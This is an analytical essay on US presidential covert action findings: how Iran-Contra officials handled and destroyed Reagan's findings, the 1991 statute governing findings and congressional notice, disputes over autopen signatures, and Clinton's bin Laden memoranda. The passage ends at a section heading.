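The CIA's demands for a signature gave the rule a force it did not have among Reagan's own aides. The 1974 ban on spending applied to the agency, and a signature shifted much of the responsibility from its officials to the president, so they had reason to want one whatever they thought of the policy. McMahon thought poorly of it, believing that the sales traded arms for hostages and that the weapons would end up helping Ayatollah Khomeini's regime, but he still pressed for the signature.

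However, the CIA accepted the signed finding without getting a copy. The White House normally gave copies of each finding to the CIA and other agencies, but this time nobody made any. Paul Thompson, Poindexter's military assistant, kept the original in his safe. McMahon said he knew of no other occasion when this had happened. CIA officials knew that Reagan had signed, because they discussed it at a meeting the same day, but they could not have produced the document if anyone had challenged them.

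The finding also failed to inform the cabinet. On 5 December, Poindexter briefed Shultz by telephone about the dealings with Iran but did not mention the finding. Two days later, Reagan met his senior advisers at the White House. Weinberger argued that the sales would violate the Arms Export Control Act, which restricted other countries from passing on American weapons. By Shultz's account, Reagan answered that Americans would "never forgive me" if he failed to free the hostages "over this legal question". According to McMahon and Weinberger, nobody at the meeting mentioned the November missiles or the finding, not even McMahon, who was there in Casey's place and had pressed hardest for the signature. Weinberger returned to the Pentagon believing the plan had been abandoned.

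*Iran-Contra Affair* shows that the Pentagon also had a secret document. Glenn Rudd, a defense official, had written a two-page paper concluding that the Arms Export Control Act left no way to send the missiles to Iran without notifying Congress. Richard Armitage, an assistant secretary of defense, told Rudd to destroy the drafts and kept the only copy in his safe, but he then used its argument to brief Weinberger for the White House meeting. The paper could still influence the decision because Armitage was willing to use it, whereas Poindexter kept the finding from people who might have used it against the policy.

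### The draft Reagan signed by mistake

On 2 January 1986 Amiram Nir, an adviser to Israel's prime minister, brought a new plan to Washington. Israel would sell Iran 4,000 TOW missiles, and the United States would replace them if Iran secured the release of the five remaining American hostages. Poindexter saw at once that the plan needed a finding. He wrote in his notes, "Covert Finding - already pregnant for 500," referring to the missiles that Israel had shipped in 1985 without a finding.

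According to *Iran-Contra Affair*, a CIA lawyer who knew nothing of the December finding wrote the first draft and included the usual instruction to report to the intelligence committees. Sporkin put that instruction in brackets and wrote above it an order not to report until the president directed otherwise. He wanted Reagan to choose between the two. North then removed that choice by producing a version with only the order not to report. Poindexter had approved the change, and North assumed that Reagan had too.

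The early drafts also left out the hostages. According to Sporkin, North said the State Department feared that mentioning them would make the plan look like a trade of hostages for arms. Sporkin thought the hostages were too important to omit, and Casey agreed. Meanwhile, North revised a covering memorandum for the president, deleting a statement that the Israeli sales would technically violate the Arms Export Control Act and adding a recommendation that Reagan withhold notice from Congress.

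Poindexter showed Reagan the draft finding at the morning briefing on 6 January. He meant it only for discussion, since the other advisers had not yet reviewed it. Reagan did not realise this, and he read and signed it. The National Security Council debated the plan the next day, and only Shultz and Weinberger objected, as they had before. Shultz, who had not been told that the president had already signed, left "puzzled, distressed".

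Reagan agreed with the finding he had signed, and another replaced it 11 days later, so the mistake probably did little harm by itself. But a signature is meant to show that deliberation has ended, and Reagan signed this one before the full council had met, which a reader could not have learned from the document alone.

### The finding of 17 January

The plan changed over the next ten days. CIA lawyers warned that Israel could not legally pass on American missiles without notice to Congress. The planners decided instead that the Defense Department would sell missiles to the CIA, which would send them to Iran through Secord. The United States would now be the seller, and Secord's companies would handle Iran's payments.

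North had first wanted Secord to buy the missiles directly from the Pentagon, as a CIA "agent" in name only. George Clarke, one of Sporkin's staff lawyers, refused to endorse this and recorded in a memorandum that he had done so "despite repeated urgings to concur". Sporkin then advised Casey that the CIA should take control of the missiles itself. As in November, CIA lawyers affected how the operation ran because North needed their agreement.

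The finding that Reagan signed on 17 January differed from the 6 January draft only in the added words "third parties". The new plan for the United States to sell the missiles directly appeared only in the covering memorandum, which North drafted and Poindexter signed. Reagan did not read the memorandum. Poindexter briefed him from it and marked the president's approval on it by hand, which was the only written sign that Reagan had approved the new arrangement. Poindexter also noted that Vice President George Bush, Regan and Poindexter's deputy had been present.

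Reagan understood the main point. In his diary that day he wrote that the effort "involves selling TOW anti-tank missiles to Iran" and that "I gave a go ahead." It is less clear how much of the rest he understood. The memorandum correctly reported that Shultz and Weinberger opposed the plan, but it described Secord only as "an authorized agent". It also included Israel's fear that Iran was losing ground in its war with Iraq. Shultz, Weinberger and McMahon all testified that this assessment contradicted American intelligence.

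The full text of the January finding appears in the Associated Press' *Text of Reagan ‘Finding’ That OKd Arms Sale*. Its three aims were a more moderate government in Iran, better intelligence, and the release of the hostages. Reagan directed the CIA's director to "refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress" until he gave further instructions. The January finding did not ratify anything officials had already done. The Associated Press introduced it as retroactive, but that description fits the December finding.

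Reagan had legal advice that he could keep Congress uninformed. In 1981 an earlier attorney general, William French Smith, had concluded that a president could transfer arms outside the usual export laws if he told the two intelligence committees. Meese advised Reagan that he need not tell any member of Congress in advance, not even the Gang of Eight. Sporkin had suggested a compromise, telling the senior members of the intelligence committees once the operation had succeeded. The administration later argued that notice would not be "timely" until the hostages were safe, a reading that set no limit on the delay. Congress learned of the sales from the press almost ten months after Reagan signed.

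The secrecy extended to Reagan's cabinet. Weinberger testified that Poindexter told him to make the missiles available, but that he knew of no finding. Shultz said he did not even know of the decision, and at lunch on 17 January he argued against what he thought was still a proposal. In the Los Angeles Times' *Poindexter Shielded Iran Deal Details, Sources Say*, an unnamed official said that Poindexter and North had kept the operation "off-line" to avoid the normal review, which had stopped at least one of Casey's earlier projects. This account comes from one anonymous source, but it fits how they behaved. If it is right, they were more worried about the review than about needing the president's signature.

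### The diversion

No finding covered North's operation for the Contras or the use of Iranian money to pay for it. The diversion began with the HAWK shipment. Israel had advanced the Enterprise $1 million to transport 120 missiles, but only 18 were moved. More than $800,000 was left over, and North told the Enterprise to spend it on the Contras. During 1986, after delivery costs, the Enterprise took in about $16 million more from Iran than it paid the CIA for the weapons. Walsh estimated that about $4 million of the Iranian money went to the Contras.

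According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Iran--Contra Hearings*, Poindexter told the congressional committees in July 1987 that North had proposed the diversion in February 1986 and that he had approved it immediately. He took responsibility for the decision, saying, "The buck stops here with me." He said he was convinced that Reagan would have agreed, but he chose not to ask so that he could "provide some future deniability for the President" if the story leaked.

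This was another case of executive deniability. Poindexter also justified the diversion as "the implementation of a very clear policy", because Reagan had already encouraged foreign governments and private citizens to give the Contras money. He was treating a general approval as permission for a specific operation, which the Church Committee had condemned.

Nobody involved in the diversion insisted on a finding, so the rule requiring one did not stop Poindexter. The HAWK shipment had used a CIA plane, and the agency's officials wanted a signature to protect themselves. The diverted money passed through private companies, and the people who ran them had no such worry. Asking Reagan for a finding would also have told him about the diversion, which Poindexter wanted to keep from him. The January finding did make it easier to show afterwards that the diversion was unauthorized because, as Walsh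 pointed out, its stated purposes did not include paying the Contras or making a profit.

One reason to doubt Poindexter's account is that it cleared the president he had served. He also gave it under a promise that prosecutors would not use it against him. Arthur Liman, the Senate committee's chief counsel, said it was up to the public to judge whether the account was the truth or a "cover story". North testified that Casey had planned for North, and if necessary Poindexter, to take the blame as the "fall guy". North's assistant, Robert Earl, recalled that after a call from Reagan, North said the president had told him it was important that the president not know. North said Earl had misheard, and that Reagan's words were "I just didn't know."

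### How Poindexter destroyed the December finding

After the press exposed the missile sales, Poindexter briefed Reagan's senior advisers on 10 November 1986 and congressional leaders on 12 November. Both times he began with the finding of 17 January and concealed American approval of the 1985 shipments. Reagan and other officials who knew his account was false did not correct him. The January finding was a convenient starting point for this account, which the December finding would have contradicted.

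On 21 November, Meese told Poindexter that he would send staff to look at the documents. Thompson brought the findings from his safe, pulled out the December one, and remarked that people would have a field day with it. Poindexter read it, tore it up and put the pieces in the burn basket behind his desk. He testified that the finding would have been a "significant political embarrassment to the President", and that Reagan had not authorised him to destroy it.

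Three days later Meese told the senior advisers that the November shipment might have broken the law if it had gone ahead without a finding, but that the president "did not know" of it. Two days earlier, Shultz had told Meese that Reagan admitted having known. In *Edwin Meese III*, Independent Counsel Walsh concluded that Meese had been "building a case of deniability" for Reagan instead of searching for the truth. The legal requirement for a finding had created a reason to deny that Reagan knew, because knowing of a shipment that lacked one put him in a more dangerous position. The destroyed document would have undercut Meese's public statement on 25 November that Reagan had learned of the shipment only in February 1986, though it would not have proved that Reagan knew before the plane took off.

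Investigators still established that Reagan had signed a finding. They had Poindexter's notes of the 5 December briefing, an unsigned copy of the text, and testimony from Poindexter and from CIA officials who had known of the signature at the time. Reagan said he did not remember signing the finding but did not deny that he had. Until Poindexter testified, the White House had maintained that Reagan had not signed. The CIA's insistence on a finding had therefore produced useful evidence, even though the agency never received a copy. A copy in the CIA's files would have helped much more, because Poindexter could not have destroyed the evidence by emptying one safe, and investigators would have depended less on his willingness to admit what he had done.

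### What happened to those responsible

Walsh found no credible evidence that Reagan had broken a criminal law. He could not prove that Reagan knew of the diversion or how far North controlled the supply of the Contras. But he doubted that Reagan would have tolerated Iran's broken promises through 1986 unless he knew that the sales were funding the Contras. Poindexter denied telling Reagan, and North had destroyed many of the records. Walsh's suspicion is reasonable, but Reagan's strong wish to free the hostages could also explain his patience.

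The evidence on the missile sales was much stronger. Walsh concluded that Reagan had approved the 1985 shipments in advance, and that the facts suggested he had at least gone along with the effort to hide this in November 1986. But Walsh could not prove criminal intent. Reagan seemed sincerely to believe that he had not traded arms for hostages, and when Walsh interviewed him in 1992 he remembered little of the events. The executive branch therefore failed in two ways. It concealed missile sales that Reagan had knowingly authorised, and it carried out the diversion on the authority of an aide who says he never asked Reagan.

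Prosecutors faced a further obstacle, because the laws on findings and notice to Congress carried no criminal penalty. Walsh could prosecute violations only by charging a conspiracy to defraud the government through deceit. He brought that charge against Poindexter, North, Secord and Hakim, and the trial judge ruled it legally valid. But the Reagan administration refused to declassify information that North needed for his defence, and the judge dismissed the charge. Most of the remaining cases concerned money, lies to Congress or destroyed records.

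| Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robert McFarlane | National security adviser until December 1985 | Pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress; later received a pardon |
| John Poindexter | His successor | A jury convicted him on five felony counts in 1990; an appeals court reversed the verdict in 1991 |
| Oliver North | NSC staff | A jury convicted him on three counts in 1989; an appeals court reversed the verdict, and the case ended in 1991 |
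| Richard Secord and Albert Hakim | The Enterprise | Secord pleaded guilty to a felony and Hakim to a misdemeanour |
| Clair George | Head of CIA operations | A jury convicted him of false statements and perjury; later received a pardon |
| Duane Clarridge | CIA division chief | Received a pardon while awaiting trial |
| Alan Fiers | Head of the CIA's Central American task force | Pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress; later received a pardon |
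| Elliott Abrams | Assistant secretary of state | Pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress; later received a pardon |
| Caspar Weinberger | Secretary of defense | Received a pardon less than two weeks before his trial |

Congress unintentionally weakened the cases against North and Poindexter when it obtained their testimony by promising that prosecutors would not use it against them. The appeals court reversed both convictions out of concern that the televised testimony had affected the trials.

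Bush, by then president, issued the pardons on 24 December 1992. Weinberger's lawyers had said they intended to call Bush as a witness. Bush had known of the missile sales at the time and had failed to hand over a diary that investigators had requested. Weinberger's pardon ended the last trial that might have shown what the most senior officials had known.

The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) placed the ultimate responsibility on Reagan without needing proof of a crime. They concluded that if he did not know what his advisers were doing, "he should have". The Church Committee had used the same standard for earlier presidents, and it was still needed after findings were required.

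Eight Republican members of the committees, including Representative Dick Cheney, signed a dissent that defended Reagan on constitutional grounds. They argued that the framers' intentions, the practice of early presidents and court decisions all supported broad presidential power over foreign affairs. They also called on Congress to stop its own leaks, which was relevant to whether Reagan could safely have told Congress about the missiles. Other Republicans on the committees did not sign.

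This defence had some merit for the missile sales. Walsh accepted that Reagan's fear for the hostages' lives was not frivolous, and he thought the 1980 act deferred so much to the president that it would have been a poor basis for prosecution. The majority replied that the intelligence committees regularly received the government's most sensitive secrets, and that the risk of congressional leaks could not explain why Poindexter and North had also hidden their work from cabinet members. But presidential power is a poor defence of the diversion because, if Poindexter told the truth, he made that decision himself and kept it from the president.

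## What must a president sign today?

Well before the Iran arms sales, Reagan had ordered his administration to put findings in writing, but his aides had not always obeyed. Between 1987 and 1991 Congress moved most of that rule into law, where a later president could not quietly change it. The longest dispute was over how soon Congress must be told of a finding. The two sides argued much less about the signature, and the statute is loose on that point.

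### From a directive to a statute

On 1 July 1987 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sent a list of proposals to Frank Carlucci, then the national security adviser. According to the committee's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988), it wanted a finding before every covert action and no retroactive findings. It would accept oral approval only in an emergency, and the president would then have to sign a written version immediately and explain why the action began without one.

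Reagan adopted much of this in a new directive, *NSDD 286*. Its declassified extract required a signed finding before a covert action began "in all but the rarest of circumstances". If there was no time, someone had to record the president's oral approval as it was given and submit a finding for signature within two working days. Each proposal had to include its goals, its risks, the agencies taking part, and any expected role for private people or foreign governments. A group of senior NSC members had to review it before the president decided. The directive also barred the NSC staff from running covert actions, which North had done.

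Two of its rules went further than anything Congress later enacted. The senior group had to review every covert action at least once a year, and a finding lapsed unless the president renewed it in writing within 30 days or gave some other direction. The NSC's executive secretary kept the record copy of each signed finding, and the CIA's director and the other members of the group received copies.

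But a president can rewrite a directive without warning. The Senate committee also had evidence that officials might not know what a directive contained, since Donald Regan, Reagan's chief of staff, had claimed ignorance of the one in force during the Iran sales. And the new directive let the president put off telling Congress for as long as he liked. The White House required only that the senior group reconsider the delay every ten days.

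In September 1987 Senator William Cohen and seven colleagues introduced a bill to write the rules into law. It would have given the president at most 48 hours to tell at least a few congressional leaders about a finding. Carlucci, by then secretary of defense, opposed the deadline, and Charles Cooper of the Justice Department testified that it would infringe the president's constitutional powers. John McMahon, who as the CIA's deputy director had pressed for Reagan's signature in 1985, supported the deadline. The committee approved the bill 13 to 2, but it did not become law.

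President George Bush instead assured the committees in writing that he expected to notify them beforehand in almost every case, and otherwise "within a few days", but that the Constitution might allow him to wait longer. Congress settled for this and passed a new bill without a fixed deadline in the last days of its 1990 session. The administration had told Congress that Bush would sign it.

He refused on 30 November. In a memorandum explaining why, Bush (1990) objected mainly to a sentence that treated any American "request" to a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action as a covert action itself. He argued that nobody could tell which conversations would count and that American diplomats would become afraid to hold sensitive discussions. The committees' chairmen had assured him the day before that they did not mean to cover preliminary contacts, but the sentence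 made no such exception. The provision did address a real weakness, since Reagan's aides had sustained the Contras partly by asking other governments for help.

Congress dropped the sentence. The House approved the final text 419 to 4 on 31 July 1991, according to Voteview, and Bush signed it on 14 August. In his signing statement, Bush (1991) still claimed the authority to withhold information from Congress if disclosure could significantly impair foreign relations or national security. The act repealed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment and replaced it with rules for the whole government.

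### Which operations need a finding

The rules on findings are now in section 3093 of title 50 of the United States Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. The section defines covert action as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" when the government intends to hide its role. The Congressional Research Service (2006) considered this definition, the first in any statute, the most important change of 1991, but Bush thought the definition was unnecessary.

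The definition leaves out activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, as well as traditional diplomatic, military and law enforcement work and routine support for it. The military exception is the hardest to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019) explains that the armed forces need no finding to hide their part in an activity that prepares for a larger, acknowledged operation. Members of Congress have worried that the Pentagon too freely labels its activities as this kind of preparation. A president therefore signs nothing for some secret operations that look much like covert action.

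### The conditions a finding must meet

Under subsection (a), the president must determine that a covert action is important to national security, as the 1974 law required, and that it is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) explains that the word "identifiable" was meant to stop officials from writing vague aims or inventing a purpose afterwards. The subsection sets five further conditions, most of which respond to failures in 1985 and 1986.

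A finding must be in writing. If the country has to act at once, the president can still approve an action orally, but someone must record the decision when it is made and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours. The committee wanted to prevent subordinates from claiming an oral approval that nobody could check, which had been the problem with the 1985 missile shipments.

**Past acts.** A finding is supposed to make the president decide before an action begins, so it may not approve anything that has already happened, apart from what the 48-hour rule allows. This rules out a sentence like the one in the December 1985 finding that "ratified" earlier help with the shipments. The congressional Iran-Contra committees had argued that ratification belongs to commercial law, where a business may accept a deal its agent has already made.

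**Agencies.** A finding must name every agency that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it. The rule covers every government "entity", and the Senate committee made clear that this includes the president's executive office, so Cooper's argument that the NSC staff needed no finding would now fail. Government employees outside the CIA who take part must follow either the CIA's regulations or written ones from their own agency. The committee did not expect a finding to list agencies that gave only routine help, such as refuelling an aircraft.

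A finding must state whether the government expects to use third parties, such as a foreign government or a private network, in any significant way, but it need not name them. This is a weak response to the Iran affair, because the finding of 17 January 1986 already mentioned "third parties" but gave no information about Richard Secord's companies. In 1987 the Senate committee wanted the president to identify each third party to Congress by name or description, but under the law as enacted, the intelligence committees generally have to ask for that information.

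**Legality.** A finding may not authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute. This condition, too, is weaker than it seems. The Senate committee accepted that some laws apply only to particular programmes. A limit on open arms transfers by the Defense Department, for example, would not bind the CIA, even if the CIA got the weapons from the Pentagon. Reagan's planners had settled on almost exactly that arrangement in January 1986. The committee complained in 1988 that the Iran finding had evaded the restrictions on open sales, and its remedy was to make the president report such decisions immediately. The 1991 act kept the legality condition but not the requirement to report immediately.

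Section 3094 also bars agencies from spending money on a covert action, or directing anyone else to spend it, until there is a finding. The ban covers money "otherwise available to" an agency as well as money from Congress. In 1988 the Senate committee explained that the phrase meant gifts from outsiders, the proceeds of intelligence operations, and funds in private hands that officials could control. The diversion would therefore need a finding today, although officials could still fail to seek one.

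### What Congress receives

The president must report each finding to the two intelligence committees before the operation starts. The 1991 act kept two exceptions from 1980, which allow the president to notify only the Gang of Eight or to give notice later, "in a timely fashion". The committee rejected the Justice Department's earlier view that this phrase gave the president almost unlimited discretion, but it conceded that only the courts could settle the constitutional question.

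In all of these cases the chairman of each intelligence committee must receive a copy of the finding, "signed by the President". This puts a copy beyond the reach of White House staff, so one could have survived when Poindexter tore up the finding of December 1985. But if the president delays notice, the signed document may stay inside the executive branch, where the statute does not require anyone to keep a second copy. Only the two chairmen are entitled to a copy, and both may belong to the president's party.

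The president must notify Congress of any significant change to a covert action and of any significant new undertaking under an old finding. Congress saw the need for this rule in 1984, when the mining of Nicaragua's harbours disrupted relations between the CIA and the Senate committee. Director William Casey then agreed in writing to report important steps within existing programmes, but the agreement allowed exceptions and was not legally binding. The 1991 act made such reporting a statutory duty. The statute does not mention memoranda of notification, but it requires notice of changes "in the same manner" as notice of findings, which arguably entitles the chairmen to signed copies of these memoranda too.

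Congress tightened the reporting rules in 2010. Reports of findings and changes must now be in writing, and the committees can demand the legal basis for an operation. Congress also listed what makes an undertaking significant, including a serious risk to life, large spending and likely damage to diplomatic relations if the operation leaked. When only the Gang of Eight sees a finding, the president must tell the other committee members that it exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days the president must either let them see it or explain again why they cannot, and may repeat the explanation any number of times. The president must also record which members of Congress received each finding and when.

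A 2014 amendment requires the president to have a written plan for responding to the unauthorised disclosure of each type of activity within a covert action. The law does not prohibit a plan that continues to deny the state's involvement.

### "Signed or otherwise issued"

The conditions in subsection (a) require a finding to be in writing, but they do not require the president to sign it. The word "signed" appears only in the rule about the chairmen's copies and in section 3094, which bars spending until a finding "has been signed or otherwise issued" in accordance with subsection (a). The Iran-Contra committees had asked for every finding to be "personally signed by the President", either before the operation began or within 48 hours of approval.

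The words "otherwise issued" probably refer to emergencies. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described only two ways to begin a covert action: a signed finding or an urgent oral decision. It also expected the chairmen to receive a signed copy even when the president had first approved the operation orally. On this reading, the president eventually signs every finding, though some operations start before the signature.

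However, the text arguably lets the CIA act on a finding the president has not signed. Suppose a president approves a written finding without signing it and has an aide send it to the CIA. The president's lawyers could argue that the finding meets subsection (a), which requires only that it be in writing, and that the president has "otherwise issued" it. The CIA could then start spending. The president would still have to give the chairmen a signed copy, but the rule on copies sets no deadline, and the ban on spending does not depend on that rule. This argument goes against the evident purpose of the law, and a cautious agency lawyer would probably insist on a signature, as Sporkin did in 1985. Congress could have removed the doubt by adding "and signed by the President" to the first condition.

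### Whose hand must sign

The statute also leaves open what counts as signing. The fullest official answer concerns bills passed by Congress, which the Constitution requires a president to sign if he approves them. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, addressed the question in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature* (2005). It concluded that the president must personally decide to approve a bill but may then tell a subordinate to put the president's signature on it, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces handwriting. The office had given similar advice in 2002.

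The opinion relied on a rule of English common law. In 1701, a judge held that a man could authorise someone else to endorse a bill of exchange (a written order to pay money) in his name, and that the law would treat the endorsement as his own act. American courts followed the same principle for deeds and contracts. The office inferred that the framers of the Constitution would have understood "sign" in this way.

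*In sum, the President's use of the auto-pen* (Blackman, 2011) drew attention to an opposing article, which argued that no other person or machine may sign a bill for the president unless the president is present. The common law recognised signatures made for a person in their presence, but according to the Office of Legal Counsel, it also recognised those made elsewhere with proper authority. Presidents have relied on the office's view. *What Does "Sign" Mean?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, described President Obama's plan to have his signature put on a bill while he was abroad.

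The 2005 opinion does not discuss findings, but its reasoning probably covers them. The office drew on earlier government opinions about statutes that required officials, including the president, to sign documents, and section 3093 is such a statute. The Iran-Contra committees proposed the phrase "personally signed", which would have been harder to satisfy with a machine, but Congress did not adopt it.

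The autopen became a political dispute in 2025, over clemency President Biden had granted. Green (2026), in *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden's Pardons?*, a strongly anti-Biden opinion article, reports that President Trump declared Biden's autopen orders invalid on 2 December 2025. Green says the objection was to the lack of evidence that Biden had ordered the autopen's use, such as recordings, decision logs or sworn statements, rather than to the machine itself. Green believes the pardons are invalid, but conceded in June 2026 that no court had ruled on them and that Trump's declaration had changed nothing in practice.

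In August 2026, *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reported further evidence from internal Justice Department emails. Officials had struggled to interpret and correct grants of clemency that had not gone through the department's usual review. The emails suggest careless preparation, but neither careless preparation nor poor records would show that Biden failed to make the decisions. Poor records would, however, make his approval harder to prove.

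Clemency is also an imperfect comparison, because the Constitution does not mention a signature for pardons. The dispute over pardons matters for findings because it distinguishes the president's signature from the president's decision. Green treats Biden's handwritten signature on his son's pardon as a strong sign that this pardon, at least, reflected the president's will. A handwritten signature is better evidence of involvement than one made by machine, but Reagan signed the draft finding of 6 January 1986 by hand without realising it was only for discussion.

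If a president had a finding signed by autopen, the best evidence of the president's approval would be a record of the instruction to use the machine. Section 3093 requires a contemporaneous record only when the president approves a covert action before there is a written finding. NSDD 286 was stricter and required the national security adviser to record the president's consultations in every case and to put the decision in writing.

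### What a signature proves

The directive also required that the president receive any dissent from the senior officials who reviewed a proposal. Congress did not make that review part of the law, so a finding can satisfy section 3093 even if nobody has argued against it. The table is based on the assumption that a committee chairman already holds the signed copy, since people outside the White House cannot use a copy kept in its safe as evidence.

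| Matter | What the signed copy proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The document went out under the president's signature, which makes a later denial hard to believe | That the president gave the order to sign, if a machine or an aide made the mark |
| Time | The finding existed by the day the chairman received it | The exact time of approval, since section 3093 does not require a date on the finding, or that the operation had not yet begun |
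| Scope | Which aims, agencies and kinds of outside help the finding covered | Who the outsiders were, or which particular acts the president expected under a broad aim |
| Reading | That the president had a chance to read the finding, if the signature is handwritten | That the president read it, or read the memorandum that came with it |
| Understanding | Nothing directly | That the president knew what the operation involved and what could go wrong |
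| Judgment | Nothing directly | That the president heard objections, compared alternatives or thought the risks worth taking |

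## Has the signed finding restrained presidents since 1991?

A signed finding is good evidence of what a president approved, but evidence that having to sign made a president hold back is much harder to find. The clearest public example since 1991 is a memorandum about Osama bin Laden that President Clinton narrowed by hand in February 1999, and nobody has been able to explain why he did it.

Restraint could show up as a president refusing to sign a proposal or striking out part of it, or as a drop in the number of operations after a new rule moved approval from commanders to the president. But findings are classified, and the government does not publish how many have been signed. Presidents need not report the drafts they turn down, so even Congress may never hear of them. Officials may also drop an idea before writing it down because they expect a refusal.

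The public cases are a skewed sample, because an operation that a president quietly declined leaves journalists and investigators little to look into. Findings may therefore be more effective than they appear. But this skew is not evidence of many hidden successes, and the former officials who describe such successes often have the CIA's reputation to defend.

### What insiders say about the review

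In *Executive Secrets*, former CIA officer Daugherty (2004) describes in detail how covert action proposals reach the president. He argues that once presidents had to sign their names to covert actions, and could no longer deny knowing about them, the White House needed a regular process for reviewing proposals. President Carter set up the first standard process, and his successors changed it.

Under Clinton, only the president or the national security adviser could ask the CIA to plan a covert action. The CIA division that would run it worked out the options with its own lawyer and drafted a finding. The division compared the likely gains with the danger to human life and the damage to American interests if the operation became public. It left White House advisers to judge the political risk to the president. A panel from the operations directorate then examined the plan, followed by the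 Covert Action Review Group, which Robert Gates had created in 1986 as the CIA's deputy director. The group included the agency's general counsel and four deputy directors. As many as 13 agencies could then join a further review at the White House before senior officials considered the proposal.

The CIA panels often required changes, and the Covert Action Review Group commonly met several times before it agreed on a draft. So the process narrowed proposals, although Daugherty describes this as routine and does not say which operations it changed. The review was better placed to improve a plan than to stop one, because the White House had asked for the plan. Daugherty complains that Clinton's aides often requested a list of covert options without having a policy for them to support.

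Daugherty's examples of abandoned proposals all predate the 1991 act. Soon after Reagan took office, the House intelligence committee persuaded the White House by letter to drop a plan for Africa. Reagan later proposed to overthrow Manuel Noriega, the dictator of Panama. He had reportedly already signed the finding and had to rescind it because members of the oversight committees thought Noriega might be killed. President George H. W. Bush also proposed a plan against Noriega, which the members considered too vague.

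In the first Noriega case, Reagan was stopped by the duty to show the finding to people who could object to it, not by the need to sign it. Daugherty does not know whether presidents backed down in such cases because the arguments convinced them or because they feared that powerful legislators would retaliate against other programmes. The committees could also refuse money, take a dispute to the full House or Senate, or leak the plan to the press.

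Daugherty is sympathetic to the CIA and wrote the book to show that it had acted on presidents' orders. He is wrong about at least one point of law. He says the 1991 act kept a 48-hour deadline for notifying Congress, but Congress never enacted that deadline. He is more reliable on the CIA's internal procedures, which he knew at first hand. But his claim that these procedures left "no possibility" of a rogue operation is much too strong, as the CIA's treatment of prisoners after 2001 shows.

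### Clinton and the bin Laden memoranda

The 9/11 Commission reconstructed how officials had written and rewritten the CIA's authority to act against bin Laden. In late 1998 the CIA was working with a group of Afghan tribesmen who tracked him. Under a memorandum of notification from August 1998, the agency was to capture him and could use lethal force only in self-defence.

On 20 December 1998, US officials had intelligence that bin Laden was spending the night in a house in Kandahar. Clinton's senior advisers considered a cruise missile strike but decided not to recommend it, partly because they doubted the intelligence and feared killing or injuring as many as 300 people. Officials then turned to the tribesmen, who were thought likely to prefer a raid to an ambush. Under early drafts of a new memorandum, the CIA would pay the tribesmen only if they captured bin Laden. The CIA's leaders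 also wanted to pay them if they killed him.

Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, and George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, went further with a draft that allowed the tribesmen to kill bin Laden if capture was not feasible. A Justice Department lawyer who worked on it expected a shoot-out in which bin Laden would probably die. The administration reasoned that killing someone who posed an imminent threat was self-defence under the law of armed conflict and therefore not assassination. Berger sent Clinton the final draft on Christmas Eve with a memorandum explaining it, and Clinton approved it.

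This was very different from the plots against Castro. Officials stated plainly that a named man might be killed, a lawyer examined the proposal, and the president made the decision. Attorney General Janet Reno warned Clinton in a letter that al Qaeda might retaliate against American officials, though she raised no legal objection. The White House briefed congressional leaders. Tenet sent the instructions to his officers, and one officer read them to the tribesmen word for word.

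But having to sign did not make Clinton more cautious at this stage. The document became more permissive as it went up to him, and he accepted the most permissive version.

In February 1999 Clinton received another memorandum, which would have given the same permission to the Northern Alliance, the main Afghan force fighting the Taliban. He crossed out key language that he had approved in December and replaced it with more ambiguous wording. None of the officials the commission interviewed could explain the change, and Clinton said he did not remember why he had made it.

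The edit shows that Clinton read a covert action document closely enough to rewrite it. He may have trusted the Northern Alliance less than the tribesmen, had second thoughts about authorising a killing, or worried about how the words would look if they became public. Only the last reason would show the effect that supporters of signatures hope for. Clinton also replaced clear words with unclear ones, which is a poor kind of restraint because subordinates then have to work out what they may do.

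Later in 1999, government lawyers drafting authority for other partners reused the wording from August 1998, which allowed force only during an attempt at capture. In December, Clinton signed another memorandum that let foreign partners detain bin Laden's lieutenants without handing them over to the United States. The 9/11 Commission described this too as authority "to capture, not kill", with lethal force allowed if necessary.

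By then the White House and the CIA had different ideas of what Clinton wanted. Clinton and Berger told the commission that the president's intent was clear and that he wanted bin Laden dead. Tenet said that, with one exception, the CIA was allowed to kill bin Laden only during an attempt to capture him, and the agency's managers, operators and lawyers agreed. A former head of its bin Laden unit recalled, "We always talked about how much easier it would have been to kill him."

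Secrecy made the confusion worse. The White House had let very few people see the December 1998 memorandum. The secretaries of state and defense, the attorney general and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had learned of it from an NSC lawyer, and none could keep a copy. Most CIA officers knew only the narrower documents that came before and after. The commission found the disagreement between the two sides understandable.

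The disagreement differs from the one between McCone and Helms over Castro because the CIA in 1999 had written orders and read them narrowly, whereas Helms had taken vague talk as permission to kill. Officers who must point to a signed text are more likely to err by doing too little. The CIA's narrow reading is evidence that findings restrained the agency, whether or not they restrained the president. But the effect on events was small, since the tribesmen never attacked bin Laden in 1999, and Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, thought the CIA did not expect them to.

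Fear of blame also affected decisions that did not depend on a finding. In June 1999 intelligence officers were confident that bin Laden was at a training camp called Tarnak Farms. According to The Washington Times (2004), Berger worried about civilians near the camp and also wrote on the meeting paper that if bin Laden responded to an attack, "we're blamed". After 2001, critics instead asked why the CIA had not killed bin Laden when it had the chance. A record of who decided can expose officials to blame for refusing as well as for approving, so it does not always encourage caution.

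### The memorandum of September 2001

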